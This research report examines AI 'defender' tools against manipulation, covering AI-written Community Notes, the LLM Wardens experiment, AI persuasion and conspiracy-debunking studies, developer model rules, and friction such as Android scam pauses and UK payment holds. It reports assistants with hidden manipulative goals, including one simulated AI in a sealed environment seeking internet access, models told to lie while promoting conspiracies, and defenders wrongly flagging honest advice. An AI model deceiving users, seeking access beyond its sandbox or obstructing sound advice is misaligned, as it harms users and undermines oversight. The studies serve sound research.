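The writer starts with posts that users have asked about. One model predicts which of these are likely to get a helpful note, and versions of the language model Grok then research and draft the text. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. Once a note is up for rating, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

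Almost every step is designed to win the raters' approval, which may not always reflect accuracy. Barnes imagined a similar scenario, in which platforms tune automated context to whatever works best. The important difference is that people from opposing camps still have to approve each note. But they can only approve notes that have been written, and for 42 percent of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one.

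In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes. But only 13 percent of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

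The AI writer was worse than human writers at recognising when a post needed no note. In the less favourable ratings, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. A protective AI that adds context to everything would probably make the same mistake with sarcastic messages from a friend.

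Combining human and AI writing has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.8 percent of these notes achieved helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone. The revisions improved the notes, but a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear and the median note had only five raters, so most could not have succeeded however good they were.

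### Highlighting rhetoric and tracking reliability

Forethought, a research organisation, wants to add context well beyond one platform. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) collects its ideas for AI tools that help people reason, and its earlier *Design Sketches* (2025) describes two tools that would add context about tactics and sources. Both tools are still designs, and there is no evidence yet of how they would affect readers.

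Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading passages in whatever a person reads. An AI system would split the text into claims, check citations against their sources, and look for problems such as selective quotation or emotionally loaded language. It would then underline the passages most worth noticing. Readers could hover over an underlined passage to see a one-line explanation, or hide a whole category of highlights. Writers could run the tool on their own drafts.

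Forethought estimates that thoroughly checking an hour's reading would take about 3 million tokens (the units of text AI providers charge for). That would have cost at least a dollar in late 2025, and possibly hundreds of dollars. Costs may fall, but accuracy could be a bigger obstacle, given how poorly the classifier in the DISARM study performed. Emotional language is also sometimes appropriate, as in a warning about a dangerous toy, so it isn't always a sign of manipulation.

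Reliability tracking would add context about the speaker. The system would collect a public figure's or organisation's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check them against primary sources and later events, rate the speaker on each type, and warn users about speakers with a bad record. Users could inspect the evidence and adjust the method.

For the fund, such a tool might report that the brokerage announced a closing date for 40 offers last year and that 38 of them stayed open past it. This is more useful than knowing that the broker earns a fee, because it shows roughly how far to discount the deadline. But tonight's deadline might be one of the few real ones, and a manipulator using a new name would have no record to check. People could also protect their ratings by deleting old mistakes or saying only safe, dull things. To counter this,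 Forethought suggests tracking who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims.

### How true context can steer

Whoever adds context has to choose what to include, and that choice can favor a conclusion even though context is supposed to be neutral. A defender run by a rival brokerage could report the fund's fee every time and never mention its good returns. It could also choose how to express the fee. It could truthfully say that the fund charges 1.6 percentage points more than the cheapest one, nine times as much, or an extra $160 in the first year on $10,000, but "nine times as much" sounds far worse than "1.6 percentage points".

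The defender can also choose when to add context. If the user learns about the fee before the pitch, they can judge the broker's claims with it in mind. If they learn about it only when they are about to pay, it works more like a last-minute objection.

Li and Bakker's comparison of AI and human Community Notes offers some indirect evidence on source selection. In it, 7.7 percent of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6 percent of human notes, while human notes cited posts on X far more often. Two accurate notes on the same post can therefore direct readers to quite different sources. The study didn't measure whether this changed what readers believed.

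The choice of which posts get notes may matter more than the choice of sources. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that contributors tend to write notes on their political opponents' posts, and that they flag Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. Whether this reflects bias or a real difference in how much misinformation each side posts is an open question. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but checking notes one at a time can't show whether the whole set is balanced.

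This kind of steering is hard for a user to notice. A counter-argument has a conclusion the user can dispute, but when the defender selects the context, every fact the user checks turns out to be true, which may increase their trust in the defender. The reasons account has trouble with this case because the user did weigh reasons before deciding, even though the defender had picked them.

Forethought suggests a "flip test" for bias in AI models, in which a tester swaps the organisation or view attached to a position and checks whether the model treats it differently. The same test would work on a defender. An auditor could give it the broker's pitch with the cheapest fund in place of the expensive one. If the defender now mentions past returns and leaves out the fee, it is favouring a particular fund.

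### Several sources, rater agreement or context on request

Drawing on several sources makes it harder for one party's omissions to mislead the user. Li and Bakker told their AI writer to look for sources across the political spectrum. A defender could show the prospectus beside a regulator's page and an independent comparison of funds. This gives the user more to read, and it doesn't help if all three sources copied their figures from the brokerage. Someone also has to choose the sources, although Forethought would let users name the ones they trust.

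Requiring raters to agree is better at removing one-sided context, but it tends to leave out true notes that one camp dislikes. It also works only for claims that many people see. Only the recipient reads the broker's private message, so nobody else can rate a note on it. But volunteers could approve a note on the fund's fee and closing terms in advance, and the defender could show it to anyone who receives a pitch for the fund.

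Showing context only when users ask for it gives them the most control over how much they read. But they have to suspect that something is missing before they ask, and few people in the e-book experiment noticed concealed steering. As a compromise, DISARM interrupted users once and let them open the details if they wanted.

For purchases like the fund, a defender could combine these approaches. It would always show the fee, long-term returns and closing date for all three funds. This list would be fixed before the broker said anything, so the defender couldn't pick facts case by case. Information about the broker's incentives and tactics would be one click away. A fixed list would miss an unusual trap, such as a penalty for selling early, so the defender would still need some freedom to add facts, marked as its own additions.

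## Offering advice and counter-arguments

If the defender only shows a table of fees and closing dates, the user still has to work out which fund to buy. A defender that offers a counter-argument goes further and recommends the cheapest fund. The user can still buy the expensive one, but now has two AI systems trying to persuade them.

Advice can help people who have the facts but don't know what to make of them. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because a defender that misjudges the situation will recommend the wrong choice.

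### The LLM Wardens experiment

Wachowiak and colleagues asked 120 people to make four decisions, each with a different AI assistant. For every participant, two of the assistants were honest and two had a hidden goal. Some participants also had a defender, which the researchers call a warden. After each message from the assistant, the defender either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note of two or three sentences. In the note, the defender rated the risk as medium or high and recommended one concrete action, which the participant was free to ignore.

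The defender had instructions to step in when it saw clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt or growing pressure after a refusal. It had to stay silent about routine requests, and whenever it had only a suspicion or nothing new to add. In one note during the investment task, it pointed out that the broker kept playing down expected returns, and it advised the participant to stick to their own calculations.

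With the defender, the manipulative assistants succeeded 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent without it. The effect varied by task.

| Task | Hidden goal of the manipulative assistant | Drop in its success with a defender | Effect of the defender when the assistant was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Fewer participants chose the best fund |
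| File access | Access to all the participant's personal files | 39 points | Participants often offered specific files instead of a folder |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy that might pay less | 38 points | More participants chose the better strategy |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | Fewer participants chose the stronger candidate |

Across the four tasks, participants with honest assistants made the right choice an average of 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a defender. Most of the drop came from the hiring and investment tasks, where good advice can look like steering.

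An honest hiring consultant who compares two candidates has to say something against each. The defender often mistook this for manipulation. In one note, it warned a participant that the consultant had raised doubts about a candidate, Jordan, right after the participant had expressed a preference for Jordan, though a good consultant would also raise doubts at that point.

In the investment task, the honest broker favoured the fund with the highest expected return, or average payoff. For example, a fund that pays $140 or $80 with equal probability averages $110, which is more than a fund that always pays $100, but its worst outcome is $20 lower. Some participants were already inclined to avoid the worst outcome, and the defender encouraged them by describing the broker's interest in expected returns as potentially manipulative. Avoiding risk is often reasonable, but participants' assigned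 goal was to maximise their returns, so the defender was arguing for a different goal.

Because of these mistakes, the advice improves decisions overall only where manipulation is fairly common. If a share q of assistants are manipulative, the defender prevents a bad decision in 35.0 × q percent of conversations and causes one in 8.6 × (1 − q) percent, and the two are equal when q is about 20 percent. Half of the assistants in the experiment were manipulative, but the share is probably much lower in most real settings. However, this calculation treats all bad decisions as equally harmful, although giving a stranger access to all one's files is worse than picking a slightly too cautious fund.

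The defender may have sent fewer serious warnings about honest assistants, which could explain the difference between 35.0 and 8.6 points even if participants did not weigh the notes and reject the bad ones. In simulations, it issued high-risk warnings more than twice as often when the assistant was a manipulator. As with flags, only a comparison of responses to correct and mistaken notes could show whether participants told them apart. On average, participants rated their trust in the defender at 3.9 out of 5.

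### Weaker defenders and fixed warnings

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 conversations in which language models played the users. The 14 scenarios included a sales representative pushing a charity to buy a plan it didn't need, and an AI in a sealed test environment asking its operator for internet access. Defenders reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent, but when the assistant was honest, they also reduced the rate at which users made the right choice by 14.8 percentage points. At those rates, more than about 40 percent of assistants would have to be manipulative for the advice to do more good than harm.

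Even weak defenders gave most of this protection. In a comparison of small models from seven families, Gemma 3 4B was one of the two best at stopping manipulators while leaving honest assistants alone. A model of that size can run on an ordinary laptop, which would ease the privacy concerns about separate monitors.

Another simulation directly compared advice with a fixed notice of risk, which is close to a flag. Manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the defender could explain its warning and recommend a response than when it could send only the notice. The difference may be smaller for people, because the simulated users followed the defender's advice against manipulators much more closely than the human participants did.

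### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The defender in these experiments wrote a few sentences at a time about someone else's argument. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested an AI that argued at length against something a person already believed. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained what convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations averaged about eight minutes.

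Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27 percent of people who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant change. Belief fell somewhat even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

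Those figures come from the original article, which has since needed correction. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, which still showed an average reduction in belief of about 20 percent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

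Later studies examined why talking to an AI reduces conspiracy beliefs. *Just the facts* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was trying to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it tried to persuade people without counter-evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that the method also worked when people thought the AI was human, so it doesn't depend on people believing that machines are objective.

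The evidence also has to address the specific belief. PsyPost summarises an analysis of data from 28,000 people in which checking dates, numbers and other details of a particular theory worked better than encouraging general scepticism. This suggests that a defender will usually be more effective saying "the prospectus gives no closing date" than "be careful with sales pitches".

The method may also work before a belief has settled. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots could counter such theories while they were still emerging. This is closer to the situation a protective AI faces, since a scam or rumour may be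 only hours old when it reaches the user.

### The same method can spread false beliefs

An argument full of evidence can also persuade people of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each pick a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, and was allowed to lie in most of the experiments. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, and its arguments as stronger.

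Truth did have some advantages. In a version of the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16 percent of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. After people heard the false case, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it about 6 points below where it had started. Counter-arguments can therefore work even after manipulation has succeeded, although outside an experiment a defender couldn't rely on the manipulator to admit the deception.

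Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its ability to argue against them almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it had been told to promote. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them, which a defender that checked each claim separately would miss.

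Newer models differed widely when instructed to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a model that resists being used to manipulate people, but most leading models in early 2026 did not resist.

### Persuasive arguments tend to be less accurate

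Research on politics suggests why both kinds of argument work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Providing a lot of information worked best, and was 27 percent more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the person's background or opinions added less than one point.

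The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One of these methods generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's opinion most.

If a company trained its defender to maximise the number of manipulative offers users turn down, the defender might learn to exaggerate. A user would then avoid the expensive fund for partly false reasons, and the defender's score would still improve. Developers could prevent this by scoring the accuracy of the advice separately and by counting it as a failure when a user rejects an honest offer.

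The effects faded more than in the conspiracy experiments. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change in opinion. People probably return more easily to a political opinion than to a factual claim they have seen refuted, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Whether giving reasons respects the user's judgment

On the reasons account, a counter-argument should be among the more respectful interventions, because it gives users reasons they can weigh. The conspiracy experiments partly support this. The AI couldn't persuade people without counter-evidence, which suggests that they weren't merely deferring to it.

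The false arguments weaken that case. People responded to claims that looked like evidence, whether or not they were true, because they had no way to check them during the conversation. People who trusted AI more also moved further in both directions. A user may believe they have weighed the reasons when they have only taken the defender's word for each one.

The amount of information makes this worse. When Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors told one version of GPT-4o to be informative, it averaged more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations in that research lasted about nine minutes. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take more than 50 minutes. Few users would do that before deciding on a fund, and a defender that made 25 points against the fund might win the argument mainly by exhausting them.

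Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

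After further coaching, the debaters still lost to the AI. But its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. A similar limit could therefore make a defender's arguments easier to resist. It would also weaken the defender against a manipulator without one, though short notes more than halved manipulators' success in the LLM Wardens experiment.

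Even a short, accurate argument that the user can check might fail to respect their judgment. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), George Tsai argued that offering reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust in the other person's ability to find or weigh those reasons, conveys that distrust, and deprives them of a chance to think the matter through independently. Suppose a user mentions the expensive fund and a friend immediately gives a complete case against it. Every point may be correct, but the user never got to find the fee themselves or decide how much it mattered.

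A defender doesn't distrust users in the ordinary sense, but a bank that has one argue against every investment above $5,000 assumes that its customers are likely to choose badly. A defender can also intervene at every opportunity, so it could deprive users of far more chances to think for themselves than any friend could.

One reply is that the broker has already interrupted the user's thinking, so if the defender waits, the user may have only the broker's reasons to consider. Another is that distrust matters less when users install the defender themselves, since they may be acting on a sensible view of their own weaknesses.

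These replies work well for an urgent pitch from a stranger but less well for a slow decision, such as whether to leave a job. If an AI supplies the best arguments every evening, the user may end up with a sound conclusion without having learned how to reach it. Tsai's argument therefore applies as much to when a defender gives advice as to what it says. When nothing urgent is at stake, the defender could let the user look at the facts first and give its own view later.

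### Arguing both sides, asking questions or waiting to be asked

A defender could present the best case on each side. Wachowiak and colleagues mention a similar proposal from researchers who study how people can supervise more capable AI systems. In that proposal, two powerful AIs argue opposing sides in front of a weaker judge. The researchers hope each AI will expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed.

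If the broker is manipulative, the user is already hearing the case for the fund. A defender that argued both sides would add to that case, while one that argued only against the fund would make the exchange more balanced. An honest adviser has already compared the options fairly, so a one-sided defender would add bias, much as it did in the hiring task. Arguing both sides is therefore safest when the defender is unsure whether the other party is honest, and it becomes less suitable as the evidence of manipulation grows.

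Questions leave more work to the user. Instead of arguing that the fund is too expensive, the defender could ask, "What would you pay in fees over ten years?" The user then has to find the fee and calculate the total, and can see where the answer comes from. The cartoon dog's warnings in the AI Watchdog experiment also included a question, and the warnings worked without requiring a written answer.

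However, a question can contain an argument. "Why is this broker in such a hurry?" presupposes that the broker is in a hurry and suggests a bad motive. It is harder to dispute than a statement because it makes no explicit claim. Questions without facts may also achieve little, because the conspiracy dialogues failed without counter-evidence. A good question would point to something the user can look up and wouldn't presuppose the answer.

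Arguing only when asked avoids most of Tsai's objection, since the user decides when to bring in another view. But it has the same weakness as context on request. People who don't notice the steering have no reason to ask, so the users who most need the advice might get less of it than others.

A user could partly address this by telling the defender in advance to argue with them about any investment above $5,000 and otherwise to wait. For everything else, the defender could show a small, neutral notice that a second opinion is available. The notice would have to appear beside honest messages too, because showing it only beside suspicious ones would flag them.

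### What developers tell their models to do

General-purpose assistants face the same choice whenever a user seems to be making a mistake, and their developers have written rules for it. In the first version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told models in May 2024 to inform people without trying to change their minds. If a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the model was to state the scientific view and not argue further. Under that rule, an assistant would not have argued for three rounds against a conspiracy theory on its own initiative.

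In its 2025 revisions, OpenAI allowed the model to disagree more. The company told it not to flatter users or simply agree with them. If a conversation seemed to be heading away from the user's longer-term goals, the model was to point this out briefly and without judging, then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also ruled out steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by selective emphasis.

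Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should volunteer information a user would probably want and say when a plan looks mistaken, while leaving the decision to the user. Claude may influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. It should generally keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself.

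The constitution particularly emphasizes people's ability to reason independently, because an assistant that nudges millions of people towards its own views could affect a whole society in a way that one opinionated friend could not. OpenAI's document puts more emphasis on keeping an objective point of view and having no hidden agenda. In the fund example, both documents would let an assistant point out the 1.8 percent fee without being asked and then place the order if the user still wanted it. An assistant that kept raising new objections after the user had decided would fit neither document well.

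*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models from 2024 and 2025 behave in practice, which written rules don't show. It covered six behaviours that support a person's ability to shape their own future, and four of them are relevant to advice. Each model answered 500 simulated messages per behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user wrote | What earned a high score | Average score |
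|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A question with crucial information missing | Asking for that information | 24.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | A detailed paragraph with one false statement and no request | Pointing out the error | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | A plea for the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | A choice between an unusual personal value and an ordinary benefit such as money | Accepting the user's value | 42.1% |

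The typical model neither repeated the false statement nor mentioned it, so models did not routinely correct it unprompted. When users asked a model to make a major decision for them, it usually expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The latest models tested asked clarifying questions much more often than earlier ones, scoring between 62 and 81 percent.

These scores depend on contestable choices about what supports a person's agency. For example, someone who asks for a recommendation may reasonably want one. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets. The tests covered only single replies, and all the models predate Anthropic's constitution, so the results can't show whether its rules work.

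A model that holds back in one respect may not hold back in another. Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, scoring 59.5 percent compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's and 17.8 percent for xAI's. Yet they had the lowest score for accepting unusual values, at 25.1 percent, while Meta's had the highest, at 56.2 percent. A test of this might involve a user who loves palindromes and would rather earn $45,454 than $50,000. A model would score badly if it argued for the extra money. A protective AI with the same habit would keep talking about returns to a user who chose an expensive fund because it invests in their home town.

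## Adding friction or delay

Friction gives the user more time or adds a step before they can act, whereas a counter-argument gives them more to read. A defender can add friction without knowing, for example, which investment fund is best. It only has to judge whether waiting is likely to do more good than harm.

### Why time might help

Many manipulators rely on rushing people. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (Axiom Economics, 2025) examines scams that trick people into sending the money themselves. Under pressure, people decide in a "hot" emotional state and accept claims they would doubt when calm. The report suggests slowing the decision down, or spending more of the same time on checking.

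A delay also gives users time to get other advice. A user who has until morning can ask a sister about the fund or read the prospectus, and by then the broker's deadline of tonight will have passed or proved false.

Some experimental evidence supports waiting even when nobody is applying pressure. In *Waiting to Choose* (2022), Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova made some people wait between learning about their options and choosing. These people more often chose a larger, later reward over a smaller, earlier one.

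Delays help less against a patient manipulator. Axiom Economics rates time pressure as a limited part of investment scams, which have the highest average loss per victim. According to the trade body UK Finance, when victims believe they are in a relationship with the scammer, persuading them otherwise can take several conversations and sometimes a police visit, so a day's delay is often too short.

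The manipulator can also use the wait. If the purchase button is disabled for an hour while the broker's chat window stays open, the broker has another hour to persuade the user. A defender that adds a pause should probably, with the user's permission, mute the other side until the pause ends.

### Four kinds of friction

Friction in the fund example could take four forms:

1. A confirmation step makes the user press a second button to complete the purchase.
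2. A question requires an answer, such as the fund's yearly fee, before the purchase can go ahead.
3. A fixed pause keeps the button grey for a set time, whatever the user does.
4. A cooling-off period lets the purchase go through, but the user can cancel it within, say, 14 days.

Requiring a pause before a purchase is confirmed and allowing a cooling-off period afterwards differ in what happens if the user does nothing. Suppose 20 of 100 buyers never get round to a second step. If buyers must come back after a pause to confirm, those 20 purchases lapse. If buyers can instead cancel during a cooling-off period, all 20 stand. Inertia hurts the broker in the first case and helps in the second, without any of those 20 buyers having reconsidered the purchase.

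Cooling-off periods seem to achieve little by themselves. US rules give people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed businesses about such rights and found that customers rarely used them. Most customers who didn't cancel may have been happy with what they bought, but some had probably forgotten their right to cancel or didn't want to admit a mistake. A cooling-off period is also useless once a fraudster has moved the money abroad.

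### Prompts before sharing

Some social media companies have added friction before people share posts. In 2020, Twitter began asking users who hadn't opened an article whether they wanted to read it before sharing it. The company reported that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to share. It didn't report whether the articles people did share were more accurate.

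A question can be more selective than a general reminder. For *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help reduce the sharing of false news* (2020), Lisa Fazio asked 501 people how likely they were to share various headlines. Some first had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false. This made them less willing to share false headlines but did not affect their willingness to share true ones. The effect was weaker for headlines they had already seen.

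Researchers have tested simpler prompts, which remind people to think about accuracy, on a much larger scale. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* combines 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Researchers who disagreed about whether the prompts work on American conservatives jointly designed the analysis. In all 70 versions of the analysis, the prompts made conservatives better at sharing true news rather than false news.

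The effects are small outside the laboratory. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* describes a trial with 33 million Facebook users. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before, those shown an accuracy reminder were 2.6 percent less likely to share more in the next hour. On Twitter, three reminders a day reduced the sharing of low-quality content by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. These reminders were ads in the feed, though, and a prompt that appears when someone presses "share" might work better.

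*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts shown to participants after they had chosen to share a piece of disinformation. Of these participants, 66 percent still shared it after a prompt designed to distract them from their emotions, 70 percent after one that asked them to take another person's perspective, and 78 percent after prompts like those already in use. Some people might have changed their minds simply because they had to choose twice, so the prompts may be only partly responsible for the changes.

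*Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which a nudge to consider accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, while warning flags had no measurable effect. The result for flags conflicts with the larger body of research, in which labels on false news do reduce sharing, so the experiment is weak evidence that nudges work better than flags in general.

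Friction that only makes sharing harder may not improve what people share. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Laura Jahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated social network in which friction alone reduced the number of posts without raising their quality. Quality rose when the extra step also taught the simulated users to recognise good posts. Similarly, temporarily greying out the buy button for investment funds might reduce purchases of good and bad funds equally unless the user learns something during the wait.

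### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

People who work with an AI often accept its suggestions without examining them. "Cognitive forcing" is friction designed to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it on 199 people who had to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. An AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. One group had to decide before seeing its suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request.

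These designs reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but didn't eliminate the problem. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. A defender that relied on this method could therefore do least for the users who most need protection.

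Another trial, reported by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in *Who Goes First?* (2022), tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists using an AI tool to read X-rays. Those who had to record their own reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have defended their answers because they had already committed to them.

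For the fund purchase, this suggests asking the user to compare the three funds before the broker recommends one. That could protect the user from a dishonest broker, but an honest broker with a good reason to prefer another fund would also find it harder to change the user's mind. If the user is asked after the pitch, they may commit to the broker's choice and then resist the defender. The required reply in the AI Watchdog experiment came after the chatbot's message, and it worked no better than a warning people could dismiss.

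### Security dialogs that hold back an action

Computer security researchers have tested friction that directs attention to a particular fact. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to do an online task that required extra software. The installation window contained clues that the software might be harmful. Some versions temporarily blocked installation, for instance until people had moved the pointer across the publisher's name or typed it. People who saw these versions were significantly less likely to ignore the clues.

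A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), examined what happens when people see such windows repeatedly. Participants dismissed the same window many times before its text changed. With an ordinary window, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change by about two-thirds. Windows that only imposed a delay also lost some of their effect, but windows that made people interact with the text did not.

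A defender that wants users to notice the 1.8 percent fee might therefore have them type "1.8" instead of making them wait ten seconds. Typing the number is a much smaller task than writing the reply in the Watchdog experiment, and it directs users' attention to the fee. Unlike a plain delay, it requires the defender to know which fact matters.

### Android's pauses

Google has built a short pause into Android phones to counter a common scam in which a caller pretends to be from a bank and persuades the victim to share their screen. According to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, the phone intervenes when a user opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number that isn't in their contacts.

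The phone then warns of the danger and offers a single button that ends the call and stops the screen sharing. The user can't continue to the app for 30 seconds, which Google says helps to break the "spell" of the scam. Google started the pilot in the UK, extended it to Brazil and India, and announced a US rollout from December 2025 with apps including Cash App and JPMorganChase's.

The only result Google gives is that the UK pilot helped "thousands" of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. Google doesn't say how many people saw the warning or how many of the calls were scams, so the success rate is unknown. The caller can also keep talking for the whole 30 seconds, and a scammer who knows the trigger could ask the victim to save the number first.

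Google imposes a much longer wait on people who want to install apps from developers whose identity it hasn't verified. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) explains that scammers stay on the phone and coach victims past each security warning. Users therefore have to turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, and return a day later to confirm with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The restart ends any remote access or call in progress, although the scammer could call back during the wait.

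Users go through this process only once. Afterwards, they can allow such apps for a week or indefinitely, and will see only a warning with an "Install anyway" button. Experienced users therefore don't have to repeat the wait, but someone who chose "indefinitely" last year has little protection from a scammer today.

Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that Google began introducing the process in August 2026. Google exempted installations through a tool that developers use to control a phone from a computer. It told Android Authority that it had worked with experienced users to find a delay that was annoying but not a deal-breaker. So the length of the delay reflects what users would tolerate as well as how long a scam's pressure lasts.

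### Bank payment delays in the UK

Since October 30, 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. According to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), published by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, the firm needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. A hunch isn't enough, nor is the fact that a payment is unusual.

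The rule covers only sterling payments within the UK. Suppose a customer orders a £10,000 payment on a Monday. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for suspicion. By then it must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from them. The FCA expects this notice to explain the risk and the grounds for suspicion, unless that would be illegal. The money must reach the other bank by the end of Friday unless the customer's bank refuses the payment. If the customer's answers resolve the suspicion on Wednesday, the bank must send the payment then.

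The customer gets a reason they can check, which a bare flag doesn't offer. But they can't end the delay just by waiting or insisting, as they can with Android's pause. The bank decides when it is satisfied, and it can still use its existing powers to refuse the payment. It may also use the delay to talk the customer out of paying. Banks had asked for this to be made clear because a customer who trusts the fraudster may otherwise send the money through another bank.

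Nobody has measured how well these delays work. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21 percent lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. But a rule requiring banks to reimburse most victims also took effect in October 2024, and Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to that rule. It did not evaluate the law on payment delays.

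The 21 percent figure can't yet count as evidence for friction. Banks told Frontier Economics that they now hold more payments and ask more questions, but they supplied no comparable data on how many payments they hold or how many of these are legitimate. A proper estimate should be possible, because the FCA expects banks to record the reason, length and outcome of every delay.

### Forethought's guardian angels

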